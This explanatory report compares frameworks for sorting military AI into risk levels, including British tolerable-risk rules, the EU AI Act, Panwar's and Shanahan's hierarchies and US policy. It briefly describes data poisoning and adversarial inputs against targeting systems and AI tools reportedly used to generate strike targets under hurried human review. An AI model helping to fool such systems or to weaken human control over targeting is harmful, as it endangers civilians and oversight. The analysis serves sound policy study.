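# Acceptable and unacceptable risk in military AI, from design to retirement, and the case for legal limits

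## What makes a military AI risk acceptable or unacceptable?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from steering a missile to predicting when a truck will need a new gearbox. Governments, researchers and campaigners disagree about how to limit it. Some want a treaty that bans the most dangerous kinds, some would settle for public promises, and others would rather judge each system individually. Some proposals sort systems into risk levels, each with safeguards or prohibitions attached, and reserve the top level for systems that nobody should build or use. Any such scheme needs a criterion for when a risk is too great to take. Safety regulators worked on that problem long before anyone raised it about military AI.

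### What military AI includes

Among military AI systems, autonomous weapons attract the most attention. Once someone activates them, they select and attack targets without further human action. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists Israel's Harpy as an example. The Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and dives into it.

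A decision-support system informs or recommends military decisions but does not itself fire. In the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, according to Human Rights Watch, US forces reportedly relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, integrated with Anthropic's language model Claude, to identify priority targets and help choose munitions.

AI can also be used in the rest of an army's work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, gives the example of software that predicts equipment failures so that mechanics can service a vehicle before it breaks down.

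These groups are only roughly in order of danger, with weapons as the most dangerous. An officer who has seconds to approve each recommended target, and who tends to trust the machine, adds little to the decision, so the officer's approval does not make the people targeted any safer.

The word "military" is also hard to define. Persi Paoli and colleagues found no universal definition. Some armies only fight wars, while others also guard borders, combat organised crime or deliver disaster relief. The same face-matching program could therefore be a military system in one country and a police system in another.

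### From first idea to retirement

UN General Assembly resolutions 79/239 and 80/58 name eleven stages in the life cycle of a military AI system: pre-design, design, development, evaluation, testing, deployment, use, sale, procurement, operation and decommissioning. Resolution 79/239, adopted on 24 December 2024, was the Assembly's first on military AI, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

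The list of eleven stages is valuable for its breadth, though it is not strictly chronological, since an army normally buys a system before deploying it. The agenda in UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) spread the stages over three sessions when states met in Geneva in June 2026. The questions ranged from how early choices about data shape a system's behaviour to what should prompt a state to withdraw a system from service.

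Two checks recur during a system's life. The first is test, evaluation, verification and validation, which engineers call TEVV and use to find out how a system behaves before and during use. The second is the legal review a state conducts before fielding a new weapon or method of war, to assess whether it would be lawful.

Neither check gives a permanent answer. Persi Paoli and colleagues point out that a system that meets the standard in a desert may not meet it in snow. Some systems also keep changing their behaviour in response to new data after testing and deployment, which is known as online learning, so they may no longer behave as they did when they passed the test.

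### Likelihood and severity

Risk combines the severity of a harm, meaning how bad it would be if it happened, with its likelihood over a stated period or number of uses. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues measure the magnitude of a risk this way. They argue that a highly unpredictable weapon, or a component of one, might therefore be acceptable under certain conditions if its actual effect were negligible.

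The words "over a stated period or number of uses" matter because the chance of at least one mistake grows with use. Suppose a targeting program mistakes a family home for a command post once in every 10,000 recommendations, and suppose the mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one such mistake is about 1% over 100 recommendations and about 63% over 10,000, even though the program's error rate is the same. A commander who is told that a system is "99.99% accurate" therefore knows very little about its risk without also knowing how often the army will use it.

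Residual risk is what remains after all the safeguards are in place, and this is the risk that somebody has to accept or refuse. Catastrophic harm is harm of the gravest class, but the threshold ranges across sources from a single death to the loss of whole societies, so the term is meaningful only when its user states the threshold.

### The British model of tolerable risk

The best-known framework for deciding how much risk is too much comes from British industrial safety. In his 1986 report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk from nuclear power. HSE did so in 1988 and set out a general version in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* in 2001. It still relies on the framework and describes its principles as unaltered.

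The model has three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever the benefits of the activity. Risks in the bottom region are broadly acceptable, because they are so small and well controlled that regulators do not usually ask for further reductions. Risks in the middle region are tolerable, which means people put up with them for some benefit, provided that whoever creates the risk assesses it properly, reviews it periodically and keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In practice, ALARP means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly out of proportion to the safety it adds.

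HSE puts numbers on the boundaries, for risks of death only:

| Risk | Where the boundary lies |
|---|---|
| Death of any individual, worker or public | Broadly acceptable below about 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| Death of a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Death of a worker | Unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 a year |
| One accident at a major industrial site killing 50 people or more | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year |

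The last row shows that severity counts for more than multiplying probability by deaths would suggest. A 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident that kills fifty people averages one death a century. British construction workers died at a rate of 1 in 21,438 in 1999/2000, so a building firm with about 214 employees would also have averaged one death a century, and HSE counted that industry's rate as well inside its limits. People mind fifty deaths at once more than fifty separate deaths, and HSE built that into the criterion.

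HSE calls these figures guidelines to be interpreted with common sense. It admits that the individual limits "rarely bite" and warns that the fifty-death criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations. It derived that criterion from a single case, the chemical and fuel plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. Even an activity in the top region can continue if its operators modify it enough to bring the risk down, or if there are "exceptional reasons" to keep it.

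The reasoning behind the regions also applies to weapons. The upper limit rests on the idea that every individual has a right to a certain level of protection, whatever the benefit to others. In the middle region the reasoning is mostly about costs and benefits. HSE also accepts that society may refuse a hazard because its consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood of the risk being realised". Sometimes a ban follows because nobody can trust the controls. Britain prohibited the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, in 1967, when exposure proved very difficult to control. Campaigners against autonomous weapons make all these kinds of argument, often together. It helps to distinguish them, because better engineering could answer an objection about controls but not one about rights.

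### What war changes

HSE itself remarks that what is tolerable "may differ in peace or war". It does not elaborate, but the differences go deep.

Unlike a chemical plant, a weapon can kill people and still be working as its makers intended, so a military risk assessment has to specify which harms it counts. Usually these are harm to civilians, harm to one's own side, and the danger of starting or widening a war. Keeping a system out of service because it might kill civilians may also lead to deaths, either of soldiers who needed it or of civilians killed by the cruder weapon used instead. Critics and defenders of a ban weigh these deaths differently, but both have to consider them.

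An enemy also tries to make the system fail. Unlike corrosion in a pipe, which engineers can measure and which doesn't adapt to inspections, an opponent can feed a targeting system false data or disguise a target, and will repeat whatever trick works. Blanchard and colleagues list both data poisoning and adversarial attacks, meaning inputs crafted to fool a model, among the hazards of autonomous weapons. A failure rate from last year's trials is therefore a poor guide to next year's war, because the enemy has had time to learn how the system works.

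The hardest difference concerns consent. HSE sets the risk limit for the public ten times lower than the limit for workers, and it justifies imposing risk on the public by "the wider interest of society", after consulting those affected. Civilians in an enemy's territory belong to a different society and get none of the benefit, and nobody consults them. Conscripts, too, have agreed to little of the risk they face. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that armed conflict needs its own model of risk, because combatants and noncombatants have different prerogatives and face different thresholds. They propose that a forum of many stakeholders set the tolerance levels, but concede that it is difficult to decide whose tolerance counts.

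International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how wars are fought. The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects, never at civilian property or civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan and carry out attacks to take constant care to spare civilians and to do everything feasible to verify targets and reduce incidental harm.

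None of these rules sets a numerical limit. Proportionality applies to one attack at a time, whereas a safety regulator would want to know the total harm over a year. A targeting system that speeds up a campaign tenfold could pass the proportionality test in every attack and still multiply the number of civilians killed.

### The EU AI Act and its military exclusion

The other model comes from the European Union's AI Act, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates in force from 1 August 2024. The Act defines risk in the same way as above, by probability and severity, and commentators usually describe it as having four levels:

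- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act prohibits certain practices outright, such as "social scoring" that leads to unjustified treatment of people. Two further prohibitions, on generating intimate images of people without their consent and on generating child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (AKOS is a Slovenian regulator).
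- **High risk.** These systems are legal, subject to duties such as risk management and human oversight. Euronews (2025) gives the examples of software that analyses CVs, evaluates school exams or assesses loan applications. The EU has postponed most of these duties to December 2027 or later.
- **Limited risk.** Providers mainly have to be open about the AI, for instance by telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.
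- **Minimal risk.** Spam filters and the like carry no special duties.

British regulators estimate a risk and then see which region it falls into. In the Act, European legislators instead assigned kinds of use to risk levels in advance, so the ban on social scoring applies without anyone having to calculate the probability of harm. This approach is convenient where reliable numbers are scarce, as they are for most military AI, but a category can catch a harmless system or miss a dangerous one.

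Proposals for military AI, including one with five levels, probably borrow this structure because it can ban systems at the highest risk level without banning gearbox software at the lowest, and because it already exists in law. However, the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes or operates them. The legislators justified this by saying that national security remains the responsibility of member states and that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. If an army's system is later used for policing or disaster relief, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use. Blanchard and colleagues treat the exclusion as a gap, and offer their own framework because they found no existing one for assessing the risks of autonomous weapons.

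### Red lines, promises and law

A risk that is unacceptable in principle may still be legal. People in this debate often obscure this distinction by saying "red line" when they mean "ban".

A red line is a stated limit that must not be crossed, whether or not it has legal force. A political commitment is a public promise by states that creates no legal obligation. A binding rule is an obligation under international law, usually from a treaty or from custom (settled practice that states regard as law). For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention binds the states that have joined it, so any of them that possesses chemical weapons breaks the law.

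The General Assembly has set a firmly worded red line for nuclear command, but in a resolution that does not bind anyone. It "demanded", in the words of the United Nations record, that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that integrate AI. Persi Paoli and colleagues note that several nuclear-armed states have declared that they have no plans to bring AI into nuclear decision-making. These declarations are weaker than promises because a government can change its plans without breaking its word.

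Persi Paoli and colleagues see voluntary norms as a foundation on which states could later build firmer instruments. But Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, worries that the existing declarations discuss "responsibility" so abstractly that they could obscure duties states already have under the law.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons are stuck on this question. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed a text defining such weapons, a first step towards treaty talks, Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. In November they agreed to keep talking. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia weakened the November agreement, which left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

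## How have governments and experts sorted military AI into risk levels?

Ravi Panwar, a retired lieutenant general in the Indian Army's Corps of Signals, thinks the UN talks may be stuck partly because diplomats discuss AI weapons as if they were all alike. A ship's missile defences and a drone that hunts people can both count as autonomous weapons, but a government could reasonably want different rules for them. Panwar proposes sorting military AI systems into classes by how dangerous they are, so that states can debate one class at a time. He would start with the harmless ones, where agreement should be easy, and work up to the more dangerous ones.

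### Panwar's Risk Hierarchy

Panwar argues that giving every system the same safeguards would hold back low-risk systems for little gain and leave less effort for the dangerous ones. He therefore builds his Risk Hierarchy by defining risk levels, grouping military systems into classes, assigning each class to a level, and attaching safeguards to each level.

Panwar's scheme has five levels. He assumes that any weapon is riskier than any system that does not release one, so he reserves the top three levels (unacceptable, high and medium) for weapons. He calls everything else decision support, even maintenance software, and divides it between the two lower levels. Critical systems, such as software that suggests attack options to a commander in the field, go in the "trust requirements" level, and the rest go in the "negligible" level.

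He uses five parameters to divide the weapons into classes. He looks at what would happen if a weapon malfunctioned, not at the technology inside it, so a weapon with a neural network does not automatically score worse than one with ordinary code.

| Parameter | Possible values | Why Panwar thinks it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor-to-shooter structure | Single platform, network or swarm | Mobile platforms are hard to control, large networks are complex, and swarms can behave in ways nobody fully understands |
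| Autonomy | Semi-autonomous, fully autonomous or online learning | Less human control makes unintended consequences more likely |
| Destructive potential | Nuclear or non-nuclear | Nuclear weapons can never satisfy distinction and proportionality |
| Role | Offensive or purely defensive | Defensive weapons mostly fire over a country's own territory, where they are less likely to break the law |
| Type of target | Equipment, lethal, or people-hunting | The law of war mainly protects people |

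Panwar classes a weapon as fully autonomous even if a human supervisor can veto its attacks, doubting that supervisors could exercise much control in a fast battle. A weapon is semi-autonomous if a human makes the decision to attack, even if it flies and navigates by itself. A purely defensive weapon has no offensive use, such as the American Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles approaching a ship. A people-hunting weapon seeks out humans, either combatants in general or particular individuals. A weapon that attacks tanks does not count as people-hunting, even though there are people in the tanks.

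The values can combine in 108 ways. Panwar uses rules of thumb to reduce these to ten classes of weapon, because some values outweigh others. Full autonomy normally makes a weapon high risk, but a purely defensive role lowers the risk to medium, and carrying a nuclear warhead or targeting people raises it to unacceptable. Panwar adds two classes for systems that are not weapons, making twelve in total.

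| Level | Class of system | Panwar's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unacceptable | Fully autonomous nuclear weapons | None named |
| 1. Unacceptable | Weapons with online learning | None named |
| 1. Unacceptable | Fully autonomous people-hunting weapons | None named |
| 2. High | Semi-autonomous nuclear weapons | Poseidon, a Russian nuclear torpedo |
| 2. High | Armed swarms | XQ-58 Valkyrie, an American drone |
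| 2. High | Fully autonomous weapons on a single platform | Kargu-2, a Turkish drone |
| 2. High | The parts of a fully autonomous network that decide to fire | None named |
| 3. Medium | The sensors and shooters of such a network | An Israeli drone swarm used against Hamas |
| 3. Medium | Purely defensive fully autonomous weapons | Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defence |
| 3. Medium | Other semi-autonomous weapons | Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish drone |
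| 4. Trust requirements | Critical decision support | Software that suggests attack options |
| 5. Negligible | All other systems | Logistics and maintenance software |

Panwar tried the hierarchy on more than 25 existing weapons and seven notional ones. The results are mostly sensible, but one looks like a mistake. He puts the Israeli swarm at the medium level, although his own rule puts armed swarms at the high level. (He does concede that he may have assessed some of the values wrongly.)

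A single feature can change a weapon's risk level, as the Kargu-2 drone shows. According to a 2021 UN report, it autonomously hunted down forces loyal to the Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020, and Panwar rates it as high risk. Other reports, since refuted, said it could recognise faces and pursue particular people, which would have made its risk unacceptable. Panwar admits that outsiders may be unable to tell how autonomous a weapon is, and that its owner can easily switch modes because autonomy is mostly software. Only the developer and the user would know the weapon's real risk level.

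The hierarchy also contains no estimate of how likely a malfunction is. In this it is closer to the EU AI Act than to British safety regulation, and it differs from Blanchard and colleagues' proposal to score autonomous weapons on a risk matrix.

### Why Panwar would ban three classes

Panwar gives a different reason for rejecting each of the three classes he calls unacceptable, and the reasons match the ones that British regulators recognise. He rejects autonomous nuclear weapons because a malfunction could end in mutual destruction, and because he thinks a human should answer for using them. Here he mainly objects to the extreme consequences, however unlikely they are.

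Panwar objects to online learning because the weapon could turn into something nobody has tested, so nobody could trust the controls. Engineers might eventually solve this problem. He rates swarms as only high risk because he believes developers can keep a swarm's behaviour within tested bounds, but he does not explain why they could never do the same for a weapon that learns.

He wants to prevent people-hunting weapons from violating the principle of distinction and the spirit of the Martens Clause, which says that people not covered by a specific rule are still protected by "the principles of humanity" and the dictates of public conscience. Better engineering might help a weapon distinguish soldiers from civilians, but it would not remove a moral objection to machines that hunt humans.

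Panwar lists counter-arguments to all three bans without really answering them. The first is that some people regard an autonomous nuclear force as the ultimate deterrent. The second is that all weapons are unpredictable to some extent. The third is that armies already design weapons to kill people, so it isn't obvious why a machine that seeks out soldiers is worse than one that destroys their tank with them inside. He seems half-persuaded by the last argument, since he also argues that a human in effect always chooses the target by writing the description that the weapon matches. He still wants all three classes banned, but if states preferred to regulate them strictly, he would keep the top risk level in case a worse kind of weapon is developed.

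### Safeguards for each level

The safeguards are the least developed part of the hierarchy. At the unacceptable level, the only safeguard is not to develop the weapon. At the high and medium levels, Panwar thinks rigorous testing against a set standard should be enough for AI that recognises objects or guides a munition precisely, but he wants stringent measures at every stage of the life cycle for AI that decides to engage a target or controls an armed swarm.

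Critical decision-support software may have to be explainable, meaning that commanders can find out why it recommends something. This is meant to counter automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine without checking it. Explainable techniques are immature, so for now he would train commanders to trust the software neither too much nor too little. For negligible-risk systems, he suggests codes of conduct, good design practice, and checks for problems such as poisoned data.

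Project approval and review would become stricter as the risk level rises. But Panwar leaves the detailed measures for others to work out. He does not specify which checks a high-risk weapon would have to pass that a medium-risk one would not, so for now the two levels differ mostly in name.

### What Panwar leaves out

Panwar's hierarchy covers only physical weapons and decision support in armed conflict. It omits cyber weapons, electronic warfare and weapons meant to influence what people think. He acknowledges that these pose significant risks, but his only reason for omitting them is that they fall outside his scope.

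He gives reasons for leaving out terrorists. Armies worry about their own AI weapons malfunctioning, while a terrorist's weapon is a threat even when it works as intended. The level of risk from terrorists therefore depends on how easily the technology spreads and how useful they would find it, and the remedies are non-proliferation measures and counter-terrorism. An armed swarm that an army could justify developing for war might be rated very risky when assessed as something terrorists could copy or steal.

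Panwar expects operations short of open war, which strategists call the grey zone, to take place mostly in international waters and in space, with few civilians nearby. He therefore considers the chief danger to be a malfunction that starts a war. This somewhat understates the risk to civilians, since merchant ships also use international waters, but he is right that a weapon could be harmless to civilians and still dangerous in a standoff between two navies.

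Panwar's results have two further limits. He counts only risks, and leaves weighing them against benefits to future work. He also assumes that armies intend to obey the law, so that the risk comes from malfunction and unpredictability. An army that cares little about civilians would therefore get the same risk levels as one that cares more. He argues that assuming misuse would discourage armies from using AI and deprive them of smarter weapons.

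### Shanahan's version

Jack Shanahan set out a revised version in *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems* in 2024. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, was the first director of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that led to the Maven system used in the Iran campaign. He had looked for a formal risk-management scheme for military AI, in the United States or internationally, and found none.

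He and Panwar know each other from a series of Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from different countries. In these talks, participants with backgrounds in the military, diplomacy, intelligence, weapon design and law refined Panwar's original model. Five of them, including both generals, presented it in February 2023 at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands hosted.

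Shanahan keeps the five levels, but his top level, "excessive risks", is narrower and less strict. It contains weapons that, after an analysis of benefits and risks, "the overwhelming number of states and militaries" believe nobody should use or perhaps even develop. The prohibition may be permanent or for a specified period. His standard example is AI that replaces human judgment in the decision to authorise or execute a nuclear launch. He adds that the level "could" include lethal autonomous weapons with online learning, if they might choose unexpected targets with no possibility of human intervention. He does not list weapons that hunt people, and he would normally put other lethal autonomous weapons at the high or medium level.

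Panwar treats a weapon as unacceptable because of its characteristics, while Shanahan places it in the top risk level once nearly everyone agrees that it belongs there. States would find Shanahan's definition easier to accept, but a level that depends on near-universal agreement will rarely stop a state from building a weapon it badly wants. Shanahan knew of no system, fielded or in development, that belonged in that level.

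This probably doesn't trouble him, because he considers global bans on lethal autonomous weapons highly unlikely and values the framework mainly as a form of voluntary self-regulation. He also adds considerations that Panwar omits, such as whether a weapon's effects are reversible, how urgently an army needs it, and the opportunity costs. These additions better reflect how armies make decisions, but they also give an army that wants a weapon quickly several more arguments for assigning it a lower risk level.

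### Four systems compared

A ship's close-in defence gun, such as the Phalanx, can find and shoot at incoming missiles by itself once the crew switches it on. It is a fully autonomous, non-nuclear weapon on a single platform, but it is purely defensive and its targets are equipment, so both generals would call it medium risk.

A robot sentry that guards a border and shoots at intruders would be harder to classify. Panwar gives South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry as an example of a purely defensive weapon, which suggests medium risk. But if it fired without human approval, it would also be a fully autonomous weapon aimed at people, which suggests unacceptable risk. His rules do not settle which level should apply.

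Panwar would call a swarm of drones that hunts people unacceptable if the swarm chooses whom to attack, and high risk, the level for all armed swarms, if a human approves every attack. Shanahan would probably call it high risk in both cases, unless it also kept learning while in use. The hierarchy's two main proponents thus appear to disagree about one of the most controversial weapons on the list, which is not encouraging for a system meant to help governments agree.

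The last example, a language model that proposes strike options, releases no weapon, so Panwar would put it at the trust requirements level, below the ship's gun. Shanahan gives a generative model that plans attacks as an example for this level. He wants thorough testing but suggests that the tolerance for risk might be higher than for a physical weapon.

### Does every weapon deserve a higher level than every decision-support system?

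Panwar defends this ranking by arguing that decision-support systems have a human in the loop by definition and are not meant for targeting. The claim about targeting is hard to reconcile with his own example of software that suggests attack options, and recent wars have made it harder to defend.

In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising an attack, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. At that rate it would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though not all of them were necessarily attacked. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Human Rights Watch noted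 that US forces reportedly used Maven and Claude to identify priority targets in the 2026 campaign against Iran.

Panwar would presumably put all of this software at level 4. A Bayraktar TB2, a drone whose human operator decides on each attack, would be a level higher, and so would the gun that protects a ship from missiles. Yet one drone can attack only a few targets on each flight, while software that produces target lists can affect every strike in a campaign. The Netherlands made a similar point when the United Nations (2025) asked states for their views on military AI. The Dutch government warned that AI may increase "the intensity and lethality of conflicts" because it can identify possible targets faster and in greater numbers than humans can.

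Panwar could reply that the software kills nobody until an officer approves the target and a weapon hits it, and that the weapon has its own risk level. On this view, if officers approve targets in 20 seconds, the fault lies with the army's procedures. Another army might use the same software to spare civilians and spend an hour checking each recommendation. It would be odd to treat that army's software as more dangerous than a missile.

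This is a fair defence of the software, but it does not justify the ranking. Panwar treats a weapon with a human supervisor as fully autonomous because he doubts that the supervisor can do much in a fast battle. An officer with 20 seconds per target is in much the same position. By Panwar's reasoning, target-generating software belongs at the high level whenever its users have too little time to check its recommendations. Israel disputes the account of Lavender, but the argument holds as long as some army could use software in this way. To apply this reasoning, an assessor would have to know how many targets an army processes and how long its officers spend on each, and none of the five parameters covers that.

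### The American list of prohibited uses

A short-lived US government scheme dealt with this problem by sorting uses of AI instead of types of machine. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, published in October 2024 under President Biden, applied to AI in the national-security systems of the armed forces, intelligence agencies and other departments. It prohibited nine uses outright or under stated conditions, and listed seven others as presumed to be "high-impact".

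Seven of the nine prohibitions mostly concerned civil rights and intelligence work. Agencies could not use AI to:

- profile, target or track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race, sex or religion;
- infer people's emotions from data about them, unless there was a lawful and justified reason;
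- infer characteristics such as religion or sexual orientation from biometric data alone;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status;
- circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI output without sufficient warning.

The two remaining prohibitions dealt with the use of force. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack, or to detect whether civilians were present, unless they had tested it rigorously over its whole life cycle and trained staff oversaw the estimates. Agencies could meet these conditions, so the rule was closer to a licence than a ban. Even so, it prohibited this kind of decision support until they did, whereas Panwar would leave it at level 4.

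The other prohibition was on removing the human "in the loop" from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This is broader than either general's version. Panwar's ban covers autonomous nuclear weapons, and Shanahan's covers AI that takes over the decision to launch. Because the American wording includes "informing", it could also cover software used to tell the president whether enemy missiles are on their way.

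A use counted as high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for decisions that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, human rights or safety, among other things. The seven listed examples were:

- tracking or identifying people in real time by biometrics alone, for military or police action;
- classifying someone as a suspected terrorist or other threat, where this could affect the person's safety or liberty;
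- determining a person's immigration classification;
- uses on a separate list for civilian agencies, if they took place in the United States, affected Americans or bore on immigration;
- work with sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that might be unintentionally weaponizable;
- deploying malicious software that could rewrite itself without human oversight and spread or cause physical damage;
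- producing finished intelligence analysis by AI alone.

An American equivalent of Lavender would probably have counted as high-impact, because it would classify people as suspected militants. The malware entry covers some of the cyber weapons that Panwar leaves out.

Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to assess its risks and benefits and test it in realistic conditions. It also had to train the operators and take steps against over-reliance. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system. Monitoring and periodic human reviews would continue after deployment.

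The framework left AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Panwar reads the directive as having two levels. Semi-autonomous weapons, certain supervised defences and non-lethal weapons used against equipment go through the normal process, while all other autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials. According to Shanahan, the officials review a weapon before development and again before fielding, but the directive does not forbid any autonomous weapon. So in 2024 the United States prohibited some uses of decision support but no class of autonomous weapon, roughly the reverse of Panwar's ranking.

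The framework is almost certainly no longer in force. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded National Security Memorandum-25, which Biden's officials had written the framework to carry out, "and associated guidance". In the new memorandum, President Trump blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI.

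The new memorandum still requires testing, makes commanders accountable, and forbids using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance. It gave officials 90 days to write a new governance policy for national-security AI, update Directive 3000.09, and produce a classified annex. However, it has no list of prohibited military uses and no high-impact category, and it does not require the new policy to include either.

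EPIC, an American privacy group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the memorandum does not replace the old framework with a comparable one. Michael Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, instead sees the memorandum as one of two directives that show the Trump administration becoming more cautious about AI after an initially hands-off approach. Klare may be right that the administration has become more cautious since January 2025. But EPIC's argument is stronger on risk levels, because an officer cannot tell from a general duty to use reliable AI lawfully which uses are prohibited.

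### What China and other states have proposed

In its April 2025 reply to the United Nations, China called for risk levels, or something like them, by recommending "tiered and categorized management" of military AI, together with a system for testing and assessment. It did not describe the tiers, give examples, or say whether systems in the top tier would be prohibited. The phrase could describe Panwar's hierarchy or almost any other scheme that treats some systems more strictly than others.

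Egypt wants states to set priorities by the "inherent risk" of each application and its impact on peace and security. It puts autonomous weapons first and favours a two-tier approach to them, banning some and regulating the rest. Among other uses, it would give more attention to command and control and to target selection than to logistics or intelligence-gathering, and more to offensive systems than to defensive ones. Egypt agrees with Panwar about defensive weapons but, unlike Panwar, would not place target-selection software near the bottom of the list.

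El Salvador proposed a risk-based approach that would regulate or prohibit particular functions, especially those that limit human control over the use of force and those that reproduce biases from unrepresentative data. Like Panwar, it was also concerned about self-learning.

France wants developers to classify each system during design, according to how critical its functions are, and to repeat the checks at intervals. The repeated checks would identify systems whose role has grown since they were first assessed. Austria said the EU AI Act's risk-based approach might be useful for military AI, although the Act excludes military AI. Norway didn't propose levels, but it asked for particular attention to systems that support combat operations, including decision support, because losing human control there could cause great harm.

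None of this amounts to a full scheme. The Secretary-General's summary of the replies, in the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace and Security* (2025), lists the rules and principles that states had proposed, and none of them is a system of risk levels. The closest is a suggestion to distinguish clearly between lethal and non-lethal uses, which would not settle how to classify targeting software. Even India, Panwar's country, did not mention his hierarchy. It told the United Nations that it was developing a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in defence, based on five principles, including reliability and transparency.

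## Can the chance and the severity of harm be estimated well enough to draw a line?

Panwar's hierarchy contains no estimate of how likely a weapon is to go wrong. Blanchard and colleagues propose combining such an estimate with the severity of the harm to decide whether an autonomous weapon is tolerable. Their method is reasonable for mistakes that happen often enough to be counted, but it does much worse with catastrophes, which are the main reason for having a top risk level.

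### From hazard to risk

The method adapts a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. An assessor examines a weapon's hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. One example is an imaginary drone that patrols the edge of a town, finds enemy radar trucks and attacks them by itself.

The hazard is any feature of the drone that could cause harm, such as its autonomy, payload, range or poor target recognition. A drone carrying a cluster munition is more dangerous than one with a smaller blast, and controllers hundreds of miles from a drone have little chance to notice a mistake.

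Exposure covers everyone and everything within reach, including townspeople, soldiers, power plants and groundwater. Blanchard and colleagues also include legal principles such as distinction, so a weapon can do damage by undermining a rule. Vulnerability covers anything that would make the damage worse. Some residents may be unable to afford to leave, or may depend on medical devices that an attack would disrupt, and a badly trained crew may trust the drone too much.

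Response means measures that reduce the risk. The army could use software to keep the drone inside a fixed area, limit its flight time, or make sure someone can switch it off remotely. Outside audits and liability rules count too.

These factors affect one another, as when one malfunction sets off a string of unintended attacks. The assessor also has to consider outside pressures, such as a government cutting testing short to save time. Regulation also carries risks, because a strict rule might ban a weapon that would have spared civilians.

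All four factors influence severity, while likelihood depends mainly on hazard and response. But the framework has no formula for turning the factors into a probability, so the assessor has to use judgment. Blanchard and colleagues accept that different regulators could reach different results for comparable weapons.

### The matrix

Once the assessor has chosen a severity and a likelihood, a five-by-five matrix gives the risk level.

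| Severity | 0–20% likely | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

Suppose the assessor thinks the drone has a 19% chance of hitting a crowded clinic during a campaign, and classes that harm as major. The risk would be rated low. At 21% it would be rated high, and it would become extreme only at 60%. If the assessor classed the harm as serious instead, the 19% risk would be rated negligible.

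The matrix's lowest band runs up to a probability of one in five. Most people would not describe that chance of bombing a clinic as low risk. Britain's safety regulator treats an industrial accident that kills fifty people as intolerable if its probability exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year, which is a thousandth of the band's upper limit.

The bands also have equal widths, so the lowest one contains every rare event. A one-in-a-million chance of major harm gets the same rating as a 19% chance. "Major" is the top row, so it covers the destruction of a city as well as a clinic, and an AI system with a 19% chance of starting a nuclear war would count as low risk.

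The matrix also has no set period for measuring the chance of harm. A system with a 1% chance each year of causing a major disaster is therefore low risk over one year but high risk over 25 years, because the chance rises to about 22%.

Blanchard and colleagues adapted the table from a general paper on risk analysis, describe the categories as hypothetical, and call the result an initial framework, so it would be unfair to treat these cut-offs as a policy proposal. Anyone could replace the bands with better ones, for instance by making each ten times as likely as the one below. But an assessor would then have to tell a 1 in 10,000 chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance, and there isn't enough evidence to do that.

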